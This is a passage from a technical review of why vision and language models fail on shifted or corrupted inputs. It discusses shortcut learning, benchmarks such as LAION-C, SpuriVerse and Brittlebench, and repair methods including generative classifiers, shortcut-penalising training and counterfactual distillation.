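| Qwen3-30B (open) | 47% |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 52% |
| Nemotron-7B (open) | 53% |

Claude's score dropped mainly because it refused to answer, and Golikov and colleagues suspect that its safety filters caused the refusals. The open models had most trouble when the scrambling broke words into separate letters, and some scored zero. This suggests that the way text is split into tokens is part of the cause. Memorisation could make the best models look more robust than they are, since the problems date from 2024 and 2025 and a model might recognise one after decoding only part of it.

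Longer reasoning during training may have contributed to the improvement. Xue, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond What Seems Necessary*, trained language models to solve mathematics problems under different limits on the length of their reasoning. With higher limits, accuracy on new topics kept rising after accuracy on familiar topics had levelled off.

Their theory includes a task that can be reduced to a ring of five positions, where a system must learn to move one place clockwise but is trained on only four of the five moves. A system that can learn any rule could get those four right and still make any move from the fifth position. If it must instead produce each move by applying a single rule six times in a row, only the correct set of moves fits the four examples. Repeated steps can therefore rule out solutions that work only on the training data. The experiments tested new topics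 rather than harmless edits, so they do not show that longer reasoning is why models now cope better with such edits.

Smaller disturbances to the text still cause errors. *Brittlebench* (2026) reports that typing errors and changes in spacing lowered accuracy by several points even in the largest models tested. Claude Opus 4.5 lost about as much accuracy as open models when words were edited or context was added, but little when padding was added. The models may have been trained on less misspelled text, and some typing errors turn one valid word into another, so these tests do not identify a shortcut.

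*Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) reviews earlier measurements, including a 45-point gap between the best and worst wordings of an instruction for Llama-2-70B-chat, a 2023 model. As with rotation, searching for the worst case gives much worse figures than testing a typical change. The review also cites a study of 20 models in which paraphrases changed the models' ranking. *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (2026) summarises one study in which larger models were more robust and another in which the order of options influenced models' answers.

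In *Safety-Flag* (2026), small open models decided whether to flag a text as harmful by choosing between two lettered answers. On one set of texts, OLMo-2-7B missed 80 percent of those it should have flagged and wrongly flagged 3 percent of the others. After the researchers swapped the two letters, it missed 2 percent and wrongly flagged 73 percent. The swap shows directly that the letters affect the answer, but it does not explain how training gave them so much weight.

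### Explanations that come after the event

In *Learning Theory*, part of a research agenda, the UK government's AI Security Institute criticises most current explanations of why language models fail on unfamiliar inputs. It calls them "post-hoc stories", such as the claim that a model "latched onto a brittle shortcut", rather than quantitative theories that could have predicted the failure. It also asks for the simplest artificial settings in which such a failure is the most likely result of training.

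The criticism fits the mathematics studies well. Pattern matching could explain a large drop, a small drop or a drop in only some models, so none of these results is a strong test of the idea. The criticism applies less to McCoy and colleagues, who named the rule, counted its exceptions in the training data and predicted which sentences would cause errors. But they could not predict how many errors there would be. A model that relied only on word overlap would score 0 percent on the difficult pairs, but BERT scored 39 percent on one kind.

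Simple settings of the sort AISI wants already exist, such as Li's model with two clues. But Li specified both clues in advance, and nobody has a complete list of the clues available to a language model.

To predict before a test which answers an edit will change, in which direction and how often, researchers would need to identify a cue, measure how much weight the model gives it, and estimate how far the edit moves the cue and how large the model's margins are. The same quantities determine an error in a linear classifier. To predict the weight instead of measuring it, researchers would also need to know how often the cue agreed with the right answer in training, but developers of commercial models mostly keep their training data private.

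The swapped letters allow a small test of such a prediction. If a model has a fixed preference for one letter and no other bias, swapping the letters should swap its false-alarm and miss rates. The table compares this prediction with results from *Safety-Flag*, giving false alarms first and misses second, in percent.

| Model and set of texts | Original letters | Forecast after exchange | Measured after exchange |
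|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B, Ethics | 3 / 80 | 80 / 3 | 73 / 2 |
| OLMo-2-7B, WildGuard | 5 / 33 | 33 / 5 | 31 / 9 |
| OLMo-2-7B, XSTest | 9 / 16 | 16 / 9 | 5 / 25 |
| Gemma-2-9B, Ethics | 26 / 6 | 6 / 26 | 4 / 46 |
| Gemma-2-9B, WildGuard | 25 / 12 | 12 / 25 | 6 / 30 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Ethics | 12 / 47 | 47 / 12 | 20 / 25 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, WildGuard | 12 / 27 | 27 / 12 | 6 / 33 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, XSTest | 97 / 0 | 0 / 97 | 33 / 3 |

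The forecast is close in the first two rows and is right about which error is more common for Gemma, but it is wrong about this in the other four rows. Those models may also lean towards flagging, or towards not flagging, whatever the letters are. Adding this second preference would make the results easier to fit, but a fit made after seeing the results would not test the explanation. A test would estimate both preferences on one set of texts and use them to forecast the errors on another.

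## What more data and other repairs reveal about the cause

If an error occurs because a network relies on a feature that a change to the input alters, a repair can either reduce that reliance or stop the feature from changing. Seeing which repairs work, and on which changes, therefore helps test explanations of the errors. Anti-aliasing and built-in symmetry keep features stable when a picture shifts or rotates. Most other repairs change the training data or the training rule.

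### Why CLIP lies above the line

CLIP, which was trained on captioned pictures from the web, has high effective robustness, meaning that it is more accurate on new data than the usual linear trend predicts from its ImageNet accuracy. Networks trained only on ImageNet have almost no effective robustness.

Two results from earlier sections suggest that much of CLIP's robustness comes from its training pictures. Its accuracy on shifted test sets fell after fine-tuning on ImageNet, and networks that learned to copy its features using ImageNet pictures alone closed only about half of the gap in effective robustness.

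There are two main ideas about what the web pictures contribute. One is diversity. A large collection shows cows on beaches, in barns and in cartoons, so grass predicts "cow" less well and training puts less weight on it. The other is likeness between training and test. The collection already contains sketches and blurry photographs, so a test made of sketches or blurry photographs is no longer new to the network. Both could be true, but they make different predictions about a change that the training pictures don't contain. If diversity is the reason, much of the advantage should remain. If likeness is the reason, it should mostly disappear. (Quantity alone guarantees neither benefit, since more data with many wrong labels can make matters worse.)

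*LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) cites studies by Mayilvahanan and colleagues which found that test sets defined by artistic style overlap with LAION-400M, a public collection of captioned web pictures. We can't tell from the overlap alone how much of the models' accuracy on those test sets it accounts for.

### Six distortions that the web is unlikely to contain

Li and colleagues made a similar argument about corruptions. They searched LAION-400M for the names of the corruptions in ImageNet-C and easily found noisy, blurred and compressed pictures. ImageNet-C was a test of unfamiliar corruptions when networks trained on clean ImageNet photographs, but it no longer is for networks trained on the web. So they designed six artificial distortions:

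- a mosaic, in which another picture of similar average colour replaces each tile;
- a glitch effect, which shifts parts of the picture sideways and misaligns its colours;
- vertical lines, which redraw the picture as short coloured strokes;
- geometric shapes, between 150 and 1,000 of them, laid over the picture;
- stickers, which are 100 to 1,200 small patches cut from other photographs;
- a checkerboard, which makes neighbouring squares of the picture lighter and darker.

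The test has more than 130,000 pictures, and each distortion comes in five strengths. The answer is always one of 16 broad categories, so random guessing is right about 6 percent of the time.

LAION-C is further from LAION (about 70) than ImageNet-C is (about 40) on a standard measure of distance between sets of pictures, and models perform worse on LAION-C. Neither fact proves that its distortions are new, because a very strong version of a familiar corruption would also increase the distance and lower performance. A better argument that they are new is that few people post pictures like these.

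Nineteen people took the same test in a laboratory and gave a total of 11,400 answers. They saw each picture for 2.5 seconds, then had 2 seconds to choose a category. The table shows percent accuracy, averaged over the five strengths. The two EVA models are large vision transformers whose training included filling in hidden parts of pictures.

| | All six | Mosaic | Glitch | Lines | Checkerboard | Shapes | Stickers |
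|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average person | 47.0 | 50.8 | 71.0 | 43.6 | 53.1 | 34.3 | 29.1 |
| Best person | 55.2 | 58.0 | 78.7 | 55.3 | 63.4 | 40.4 | 35.7 |
| EVA-G | 67.5 | 48.8 | 70.8 | 53.6 | 97.2 | 81.0 | 53.4 |
| EVA02-L | 66.8 | 53.6 | 78.2 | 58.2 | 93.6 | 76.4 | 40.6 |
| GPT-4o | 54.1 | 42.8 | 65.1 | 45.4 | 80.1 | 54.2 | 36.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 50.2 | 34.9 | 46.2 | 37.0 | 84.4 | 60.9 | 38.1 |
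| ResNet-50, ImageNet only | 19.9 | 28.0 | 20.8 | 18.8 | 23.4 | 21.2 | 7.0 |

In 2018, people did far better than networks on noisy and blurred images, but Li and colleagues conclude that the best models now match or beat the best human observers on unfamiliar distortions. These models also far outperform the ResNet-50 on distortions that their training pictures probably lacked, which suggests that similarity between training and test images isn't the whole explanation.

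But the models' lead over people comes from only half of the test. On the mosaic, glitch and line pictures, EVA02-L averages 63.3 percent and the best people 64.0. The models do better than people on the checkerboard and on the two distortions that hide the object. Stickers cover about 66 percent of the object at the weakest setting and 92 percent at the strongest, and Li and colleagues think that models then rely on the background that is still visible. If so, part of the superhuman score comes from a shortcut that still works because the backgrounds are those of ordinary ImageNet photographs. Practice at filling in hidden parts of images during training may also help, in which case the sticker test partly resembles that training.

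Models and people also fail on different pictures. Li and colleagues measured this with error consistency, $\kappa=(p_o-p_e)/(1-p_e)$, where $p_o$ is how often two observers are both right or both wrong, and $p_e$ is how often that would happen if their errors were unrelated. Two observers who are each right 80 percent of the time would both be right or both be wrong on 68 percent of pictures by chance. With $\kappa=0.4$, near the top of the range for models and people, they would agree on 81 percent.

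Web-scale data is also not enough by itself. A mid-sized vision transformer first trained on LAION scored 36.4 percent, while one first trained on ImageNet-21k, a labelled collection of about 13 million pictures, scored 47.1 percent. The second model also divides its input into smaller squares, which may explain its higher score, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of the data.

### Tilted objects and larger training sets

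More data also seems to help with rotation. In *On Robustness and Transferability of Convolutional Neural Networks*, Djolonga, Yung and colleagues cut 614 objects out of photographs, pasted them onto 867 natural backgrounds, and varied the size, position or angle of each object. They tested networks trained on 1 to 13 million pictures. As the training set grew, accuracy became more even across sizes, positions and 18 angles around the full circle. The effect was stronger in the larger of the two networks.

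We would expect this if networks fail on tilted objects mainly because they have seen too few examples. Larger collections contain more objects at odd angles, and no one had to build rotation into the network. But the evidence is weaker than it looks, because Djolonga and colleagues divided the accuracy at each angle by the accuracy at the best angle, and this ratio tends to rise whenever a network improves. For example, a network with 80 percent accuracy at its best angle and 60 percent at its worst has a ratio of 0.75. If both rise by the same amount on the probit scale, to 91 and 77 percent, the ratio becomes 0.85, even though nothing specific to rotation has changed.

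They also found a much easier repair. Random cropping makes objects look larger in training than in the usual test. Testing at a higher resolution, sometimes after brief retraining on pictures prepared like the test ones, substantially improved many networks' accuracy on photographs of objects in unusual poses and cluttered scenes. Part of the loss of accuracy on those photographs therefore came from how researchers had prepared the pictures.

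### Shortcuts that remain in large models

Diverse training data does not remove shortcuts entirely, because models trained on much of the web still use them. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) looked for shortcuts in vision-language models, starting with 11,225 questions about pictures that GPT-4o had answered wrongly. GPT-4o, and then people, picked out 194 errors that a shortcut might explain, such as mistaking a sunny day for a rainy one because someone is holding an umbrella. For each error, the researchers generated ten pictures with the suspected shortcut and ten without. They kept the 124 cases in which at least one of three models was at least 30 percentage points less accurate with the shortcut present.

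On the original 124 questions, all 15 models tested scored below the 40.7 percent that guessing would give. The best scored 37.9 percent. On the generated pictures with the shortcut, the best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, scored 51.5 percent. On ordinary questions from the same sources, the models scored between 64 and 85 percent.

GPT-4o's score of 15 percent on the original questions means little, because the questions were chosen using its mistakes. The other models' scores mean more, since they show that models from different developers tend to make the same mistakes. Some of the 124 shortcuts may not be real, though. If a shortcut had no effect and a model were right 60 percent of the time with or without it, a test with ten pictures of each kind would still show a gap of 30 points or more about 13 percent of the time. With three independent models, at least one would show such a gap about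 a third of the time. Nearly two thirds of the candidates passed, so luck can't account for all of them.

Asking models to look out for misleading features helped somewhat, raising GPT-4o's accuracy from 16 to 42 percent on the original questions. Further training helped more. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned a small open model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on generated pictures for some of the shortcuts, and its accuracy on other shortcuts rose from 35.2 to 78.4 percent. They interpret this as a sign that the model learned a general skill of paying attention to the whole scene.

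This result is weakened by a 14 percent drop in accuracy on ordinary questions. The obvious answer was wrong in every training example, so the model may partly have learned a new shortcut, which is to avoid obvious answers. The held-out test also covered only about 25 of the original questions.

### Training on a corruption

The most direct repair for a corruption is to train on it. Li and colleagues did this to check that their distorted pictures still contained enough information for a network to find the right answer. They fine-tuned a large CLIP-based network on about 336,000 of these pictures, and its accuracy at the strongest setting of the vertical lines rose from 19.4 to 90.0 percent. Before fine-tuning, the network had therefore failed to use information that was in the pictures.

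Training on one corruption can also help with similar ones, as Ford and colleagues found for Gaussian and impulse noise, although Geirhos and colleagues had found no such transfer between two other kinds of noise. A linear model shows why similar corruptions should benefit. If a model predicts a number with weights $w$ and we add independent noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ to its inputs, its average squared error becomes

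$$\text{error on clean data}+\sigma^2\lVert w\rVert^2 .$$

Training on noise therefore works like a penalty on large weights, which a model needs to amplify faint features. The formula depends on the noise only through its standard deviation, so any other independent noise of the same strength has the same effect. Fog doesn't add independent noise, so the penalty doesn't protect against it.

We can illustrate this numerically with the earlier example of one broad and one faint feature. The table's last column crudely simulates fog by shrinking the broad feature's class averages from ±2 to ±0.8. The last row shows a different repair, discussed later.

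| Classifier | Clean | Noise with σ = 0.5 | Broad feature weakened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best weights for clean data | 99.8% | 91.5% | 97.6% |
| Best weights for noisy data | 99.0% | 97.4% | 87.0% |
| Best weights for clean data, features rescaled to the new data | 99.8% | 94.1% | 95.4% |

The classifier suited to noise loses more than 10 points of accuracy when the broad feature is weakened, because it relies almost entirely on that feature. Yin and colleagues found the same trade-off in real networks, where training on noisy images reduced accuracy on foggy ones.

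Li and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Mintun and colleagues, which found that augmentations meant to improve robustness in general worked well only because they resembled the corruptions in ImageNet-C. High scores on a corruption test are therefore hard to interpret.

A related method trains a network to produce the same features from distorted pictures as from clean ones. In *Distilling Vision Transformers for Distortion-Robust Representation Learning*, Alexis, Giannopoulos and Gunopulos (2026) start with two copies of a trained network. One stays fixed and processes clean pictures, while the other processes distorted versions and learns to match the first copy's features. This method had the highest accuracy in most of their tests with noise, blur or missing pixels. But they trained a separate copy for each distortion and tested it on that distortion, so the results don't show how accurate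 it would be on an unfamiliar one.

### Recomputing feature statistics

The simplest form of test-time adaptation uses the corrupted pictures to recompute the averages that a network subtracts from its features and the standard deviations it divides them by. It needs no labels and leaves the learned weights unchanged. If noise lowers accuracy mainly by pushing features away from their usual range, this should recover much of the loss.

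The last row of the table shows the effect of rescaling in the simple case. Noise makes the faint feature vary much more, so dividing by the new standard deviation reduces its influence. Accuracy rises from 91.5 to 94.1 percent. This is still short of the 97.4 percent that the best weights would give, because the right correction depends on how much information each feature has left, which can't be determined from its spread alone. When the broad feature weakens, rescaling makes things worse because it amplifies the feature again despite the lost information.

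Noise also shifts the average outputs within a deep network. As calculated earlier, it raises a texture detector's average output on smooth surfaces but hardly changes it on strong texture. For a texture that gives the detector a clean input of $2\sigma$, the gap between the average outputs on textured and smooth surfaces falls from $2\sigma$ to $1.6\sigma$. Subtracting a new average removes the part of the shift common to all pictures, and rescaling can widen the gap again, but rescaling also amplifies the noise.

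The earlier experiment on noisy CIFAR-10 pictures fits this account. Recomputing the statistics made the class averages for clean and noisy pictures nearly match, so much of the damage was a systematic shift that a simple correction could undo. But in the Gaussian theory, the slope of 0.76 between clean and noisy accuracy means that the ratio of signal to spread was still about a quarter lower for the noisy pictures.

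### Classifiers that must model the whole input

An ordinary classifier learns the probability of a label given a picture, $p(y\mid x)$. Once a shortcut, such as the grass in pictures of cows, explains most of the training examples, the loss on them is small and training does little to teach the classifier anything else. A generative classifier learns how likely a picture is given its label, $p(x\mid y)$, and picks the label for which $p(x\mid y)\,p(y)$ is largest. Grass alone can't account for every pixel in a picture of a cow, so this model has to learn the cow's shape as well.

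*Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (Li, Kumar and Pathak, 2025) built image classifiers from diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from pictures. To classify a picture, the classifier adds noise to it, estimates that noise once for each possible label, and chooses the label with the smallest error. For text, the classifier puts each possible label in front of the passage and chooses the one that makes the words most probable. The researchers trained all the models from scratch and selected them without using any information about the shift between training and test data. Each pair in the table gives percent accuracy on familiar data, then on new data or the worst group.

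| Task | Ordinary training | Generative |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 88.8 / 32.2 | 96.8 / 79.4 |
| Hair colour | 92.4 / 50.5 | 91.2 / 69.4 |
| Tissue slides | 95.2 / 78.3 | 98.3 / 90.8 |
| Satellite images | 51.1 / 27.5 | 62.8 / 35.8 |
| Online comments | 90.6 / 53.3 | 79.8 / 61.4 |

Generative classifiers did better on the shifted data in all five tasks. For hair colour and online comments, they also did better than the usual line relating accuracy on original and shifted data would predict, so a model can gain effective robustness without extra data. But their margin over the best alternative was sometimes tiny. Balancing the classes alone gave 68.9 percent accuracy on the worst group for hair colour.

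The generative image models differ from the ordinary ones in architecture and size as well as in training rule. The text experiment is cleaner because Li and colleagues also trained the same network both ways. Generative training raised the worst group's accuracy from 35.7 to 61.4 percent, but accuracy on familiar comments fell from 91.4 to 79.8 percent. Teaching the ordinary classifier to predict the text too, without reference to the label, did not help the worst group (35.4 percent). So the benefit comes from modelling the text *given the label*.

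They used a toy problem to work out when the method should succeed. The core feature has class averages of ±1 and standard deviation $s$, and the shortcut is $B$ or $-B$ and agrees with the label 90 percent of the time. A simple generative method, linear discriminant analysis, gives each feature a weight proportional to its class average divided by its variance within a class. The shortcut has class averages of $\pm0.8B$ and a variance of $0.36B^2$, so it adds or subtracts

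$$B\cdot\frac{0.8B}{0.36B^2}\approx2.2$$

whatever its size. The core feature contributes $1/s^2$ on average. For $s=0.15$ that is 44, and the shortcut hardly matters. For $s=0.6$ it is only 2.8, and the classifier gets 37 percent of examples wrong when the shortcut points the wrong way. The core feature alone would get 5 percent wrong.

The generative method therefore relies on each feature according to how consistently it goes with the label, regardless of its size, whereas a large shortcut misleads a maximum-margin classifier. In the simulations, the generative method learned to ignore the shortcut from as few as 16 examples when $s$ was 0.15, but did worse than ordinary training on both familiar and shifted data when $s$ was 0.6. Li and colleagues also say that diffusion classifiers take too much computation to be practical, since every picture needs many passes through the network for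 each label.

### Making a classifier less sensitive to a shortcut

Other methods try to reduce the weight on the shortcut directly. Pal, Varshney and Rai (2025), in *Shortcut Invariance*, first compress each picture into a short list of numbers $z$ that vary as independently as possible. During training they add noise to each number in proportion to its correlation with the label, $v_i$. They proved that for weak noise this amounts mainly to adding a penalty of the form

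$$\alpha^2\sum_i v_i^2\left\lVert\frac{\partial f}{\partial z_i}\right\rVert^2$$

where $f$ is the classifier's output and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the noise. (The full penalty also weights the classes differently and has a term for curvature.) The classifier pays most for being sensitive to the numbers that correlate most with the label.

Researchers trained networks on coloured digits whose colour always matched the label, then tested them with the colours reversed. Ordinary training gave 0 percent accuracy, while the researchers' method gave 70.3 percent. Adding equal noise to every number did not help, so the direction of the noise matters. When colour carried no information, their method was slightly less accurate than ordinary training, at 69.9 percent compared with 73.8 percent.

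The method assumes that the features most correlated with the label are the shortcuts. This holds for these digits because a quarter of their labels are deliberately wrong, which makes shape a worse guide than colour. In the cow problem, if shape were always right and background were right 90 percent of the time, the method would add the most noise to the shape. Results on real pictures were mixed. When the training data contained no exceptions to the shortcut, the worst group's accuracy rose from 27.5 to 58.9 percent for hair colour, but only from 23.9 to 31.0 percent on Waterbirds. On tissue slides, the gain was 1.6 points, less than the variation between training runs.

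### Repairing one shortcut and exposing another

Real data usually contain several shortcuts, and removing one can increase the errors caused by another. *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) explains this with a model in which each clue adds its strength to the score when it points to the right label and subtracts it when it doesn't. A clue that is right with probability $p$ in training has a strength of $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. If an animal's shape and the background are each right 90 percent of the time, each has a strength of 2.2. A watermark that is right 95 percent of the time has a strength of 2.9.

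| Misleading clue | Score before repair | Score after removing reliance on background |
|---|---|---|
| Background only | 2.2 − 2.2 + 2.9 = 2.9 | 2.2 + 2.9 = 5.1 |
| Watermark only | 2.2 + 2.2 − 2.9 = 1.5 | 2.2 − 2.9 = −0.7 |
| Both | 2.2 − 2.2 − 2.9 = −2.9 | 2.2 − 2.9 = −0.7 |

A positive score means a correct answer. In the second row, the background had contributed to outweighing the watermark, and the repair removes that contribution. The lowest score in the table still rises, and Alavi proved that in this model repairing more shortcuts never lowers accuracy on the worst group.

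The same pattern appeared in photographs of birds that had two shortcuts, the background and a watermark. Training on pictures with swapped backgrounds lowered accuracy from 97.3 to 93.5 percent where only the watermark was misleading, but raised accuracy on the worst group from 66.5 to 93.4 percent. Repairing both shortcuts raised accuracy on the worst group to 98.2 percent. This is some of the best evidence that shortcuts cause these errors, because the edits changed the shortcuts but not the birds.

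The edits have to be accurate, though. When 5 percent of the background swaps also replaced the bird but kept the old label, the worst group's accuracy fell from 93.4 to 63.4 percent. When Alavi used automatically generated edits on the standard Waterbirds set, the worst group reached 80.0 percent, compared with 94.0 for exact edits and 74.1 for ordinary training. Only 14 to 43 percent of the generated edits that were accepted had changed the background.

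Retraining only a network's last layer can show whether the network failed to learn the core feature or learned it but gave it too little weight. For the birds, where the network had first trained on ImageNet, this recovered most of the gain and reached 95.7 percent accuracy on the worst group, so the network already had the features it needed but underused them. For a network trained from scratch to tell cats from dogs with four planted shortcuts, retraining the last layer gave 19.0 percent, compared with 71.3 percent for retraining the whole network. That network had apparently never learned what distinguishes cats from dogs. Broad pretraining may help partly by supplying core features before a shortcut can keep the network from learning them.

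### Choosing a method with two validation pictures

Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, compared five correction methods under conditions closer to those of a small hospital. Most of their datasets had 800 training pictures and 200 for validation, and the shortcut was misleading in as few as 1 percent of pictures for a given group. That left eight training pictures and two validation pictures in each minority group. The methods were:

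- last-layer retraining on a small set with equal numbers from each group;
- Group DRO, which gives more weight to the groups with the highest loss;
- projection, which removes the shortcut's direction from the network's features;
- a sensitivity penalty, which discourages the network from responding to that direction;
- counterfactual distillation, which edits pictures until the network changes its answer, then has a teacher mark the edits that should not have changed it.

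The table gives percent accuracy on the worst group. All the methods except the last used the true group labels.

| Task and shortcut | No repair | Last layer | Group DRO | Projection | Sensitivity penalty | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a square; background | 1.8 | 4.8 | 50.3 | 37.3 | 53.6 | 88.3 |
| Smiling; watermark | 7.3 | 34.1 | 4.8 | 27.6 | 32.6 | 51.2 |
| Blond hair; sex | 38.2 | 35.8 | 39.4 | 38.8 | 55.8 | 52.1 |
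| Tumour; hospital | 9.2 | 23.0 | 53.9 | 62.6 | 68.7 | 45.9 |
| Tumour; hospital, one minority group | 42.1 | 60.5 | 75.6 | 65.3 | 54.9 | 36.2 |
| Ovarian follicle stage; size | 48.1 | 70.8 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 66.7 |

Counterfactual distillation most consistently did best, but it had the advantage of a teacher network trained on balanced data, which stood in for a human expert. Bender also helped develop the method. Last-layer retraining was at a disadvantage because it reused training pictures that the network had often already fitted perfectly, which left almost no error to learn from.

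Delzer and Bender warn that choosing settings by validation accuracy is unreliable when minority groups are this small. Accuracy on a group of two pictures can only be 0, 50 or 100 percent. A model that is right half the time on that group has a one in four chance of scoring 100 percent. If someone tries 20 settings that each produce a model this poor, and the results are independent, at least one will almost certainly score 100 percent. Some methods did better with inaccurate group labels than with the true ones, which Delzer and Bender attribute mostly to this problem.

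Overall validation accuracy is no more reliable. Before any repair, the network for the first tumour task scored 99.0 percent on its validation pictures, nearly all of which followed the shortcut, but 55.3 percent on a balanced test.
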